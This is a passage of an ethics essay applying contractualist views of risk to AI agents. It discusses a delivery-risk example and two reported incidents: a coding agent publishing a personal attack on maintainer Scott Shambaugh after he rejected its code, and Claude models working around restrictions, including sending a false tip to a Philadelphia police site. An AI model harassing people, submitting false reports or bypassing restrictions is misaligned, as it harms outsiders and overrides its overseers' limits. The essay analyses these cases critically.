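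Now suppose that without an agreement the agents skip the check. Non-users then have nothing to bargain with. Everyone would still agree to the cheap sensor, because it benefits users and non-users alike, but nobody would have to compensate non-users for bearing other people's risks. So before the agents can calculate what people would agree to, someone has to decide whether outsiders start with a right not to be put at risk, which is a large part of what contractualists set out to determine.

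In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin, who both worked on the original proposal, suggest a modified version centred on impartial deliberation. This would presumably stop people from getting a better deal just because they had a stronger bargaining position or a better agent. But it wouldn't by itself settle the dispute over risk, because Harsanyi's chooser is also impartial and would accept the fast policy even if all the danger fell on the depot road.

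Levine and colleagues would have an agent use a more demanding method when the information it provides is worth the extra effort. This supports the argument about information that is easy to get, but the agent may not realise that it needs the information. One of their less demanding methods maximises total welfare after giving each person's welfare a fixed weight, and they suggest equal weights as a reasonable default. The unchecked vans do very well by that method, with a gain of 50 million units and an expected loss of 10,000, and nothing prompts the agent to check whether 500 people bear the whole loss. It would be safer to have agents check how a risk is distributed before they choose the less demanding method.

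### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

The software maintainer in Yao's case was Scott Shambaugh. A coding agent attacked him online after he rejected its contribution. The agent's principal had allowed it to publish posts without review but hadn't asked for this one.

The post was about Shambaugh, so he was as identifiable as an outsider can be. Damage to his reputation was the natural result of a personal attack, not a side effect of something useful. The operator would have lost very little if the agent had accepted the rejection. Ex ante and ex post contractualists should therefore agree that publishing the post was wrong, or, if software can't do wrong, that nobody should run an agent in a way that allows it. The case is a poor example of loyal risk-taking, because at most the agent pursued its job far more aggressively than its principal wanted.

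The rules above would help to different degrees. A law-following agent wouldn't publish a defamatory post, but many cruel posts are legal. OpenAI's requirement to attend to the circumstances of those affected would count more directly against the attack. A test that only rewards agents for resisting pressure wouldn't help, because this agent's problem was that it didn't accept a refusal.

The decision to let an agent publish without review is much closer to the delivery example, because when the operator made it, nobody knew which maintainer, if any, would suffer. Suppose 100,000 operators each have an agent that publishes 50 posts a year, and one post in a million unfairly attacks one of 100,000 maintainers, who loses 50 units. That makes five attacks a year. If reading a post burdens an operator by 0.001 units, reviewing all 50 burdens the operator by 0.05 units a year. A maintainer's expected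 loss is only 0.0025 units a year, so the ex ante view permits operators to skip the review. The ex post view requires the review, because a maintainer who is attacked loses 50 units.

But an agent can easily tell when it is writing about a named person. If one post in a hundred is about a named person, reviewing only those posts places a burden of 0.0005 units on each operator, a fifth of what each maintainer stands to lose. Both views then require operators to review these posts, or to have software hold the posts until someone reviews them.

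### The false tip in Philadelphia

In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during testing or internal use. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site's operators marked it as spam, and Anthropic considered the overall impact of the incidents minimal.

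Nobody at Anthropic had wanted the tip sent, and it is hard to see whose interests it could have served, so it is an even poorer example of loyalty than the attack on Shambaugh. The police were an identifiable outsider, but the people whom a false tip might hurt more seriously, such as an innocent suspect or a family waiting for an answer, would often be harder to identify in advance.

OpenAI's new rules address a similar danger. Mowshowitz reports that they require its models to treat the side effects of their actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even when the task looks like a simulation or a test. He finds it odd that the rule mentions only side effects. The wording matters in the Philadelphia case because a tip that reaches the police is the direct effect of submitting the form rather than a side effect.

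The dispute over risk does bear on Anthropic's decision to test its models with access to live websites. Realistic tests may make the models safer for everyone, including people who never use them, and the risk to any particular outsider was small. An ex ante contractualist could therefore accept such tests, but only if Anthropic took due care. It could have let the models read outside websites but blocked them from submitting forms. This would have prevented the tip and probably made most tests only slightly less realistic. After the incidents, Anthropic went further and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

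Fortune reported in October 2026, in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Both kinds of contractualist can explain why: searching the company's own logs for forms sent to outside websites and telling the police to ignore the tip would presumably have taken little effort.
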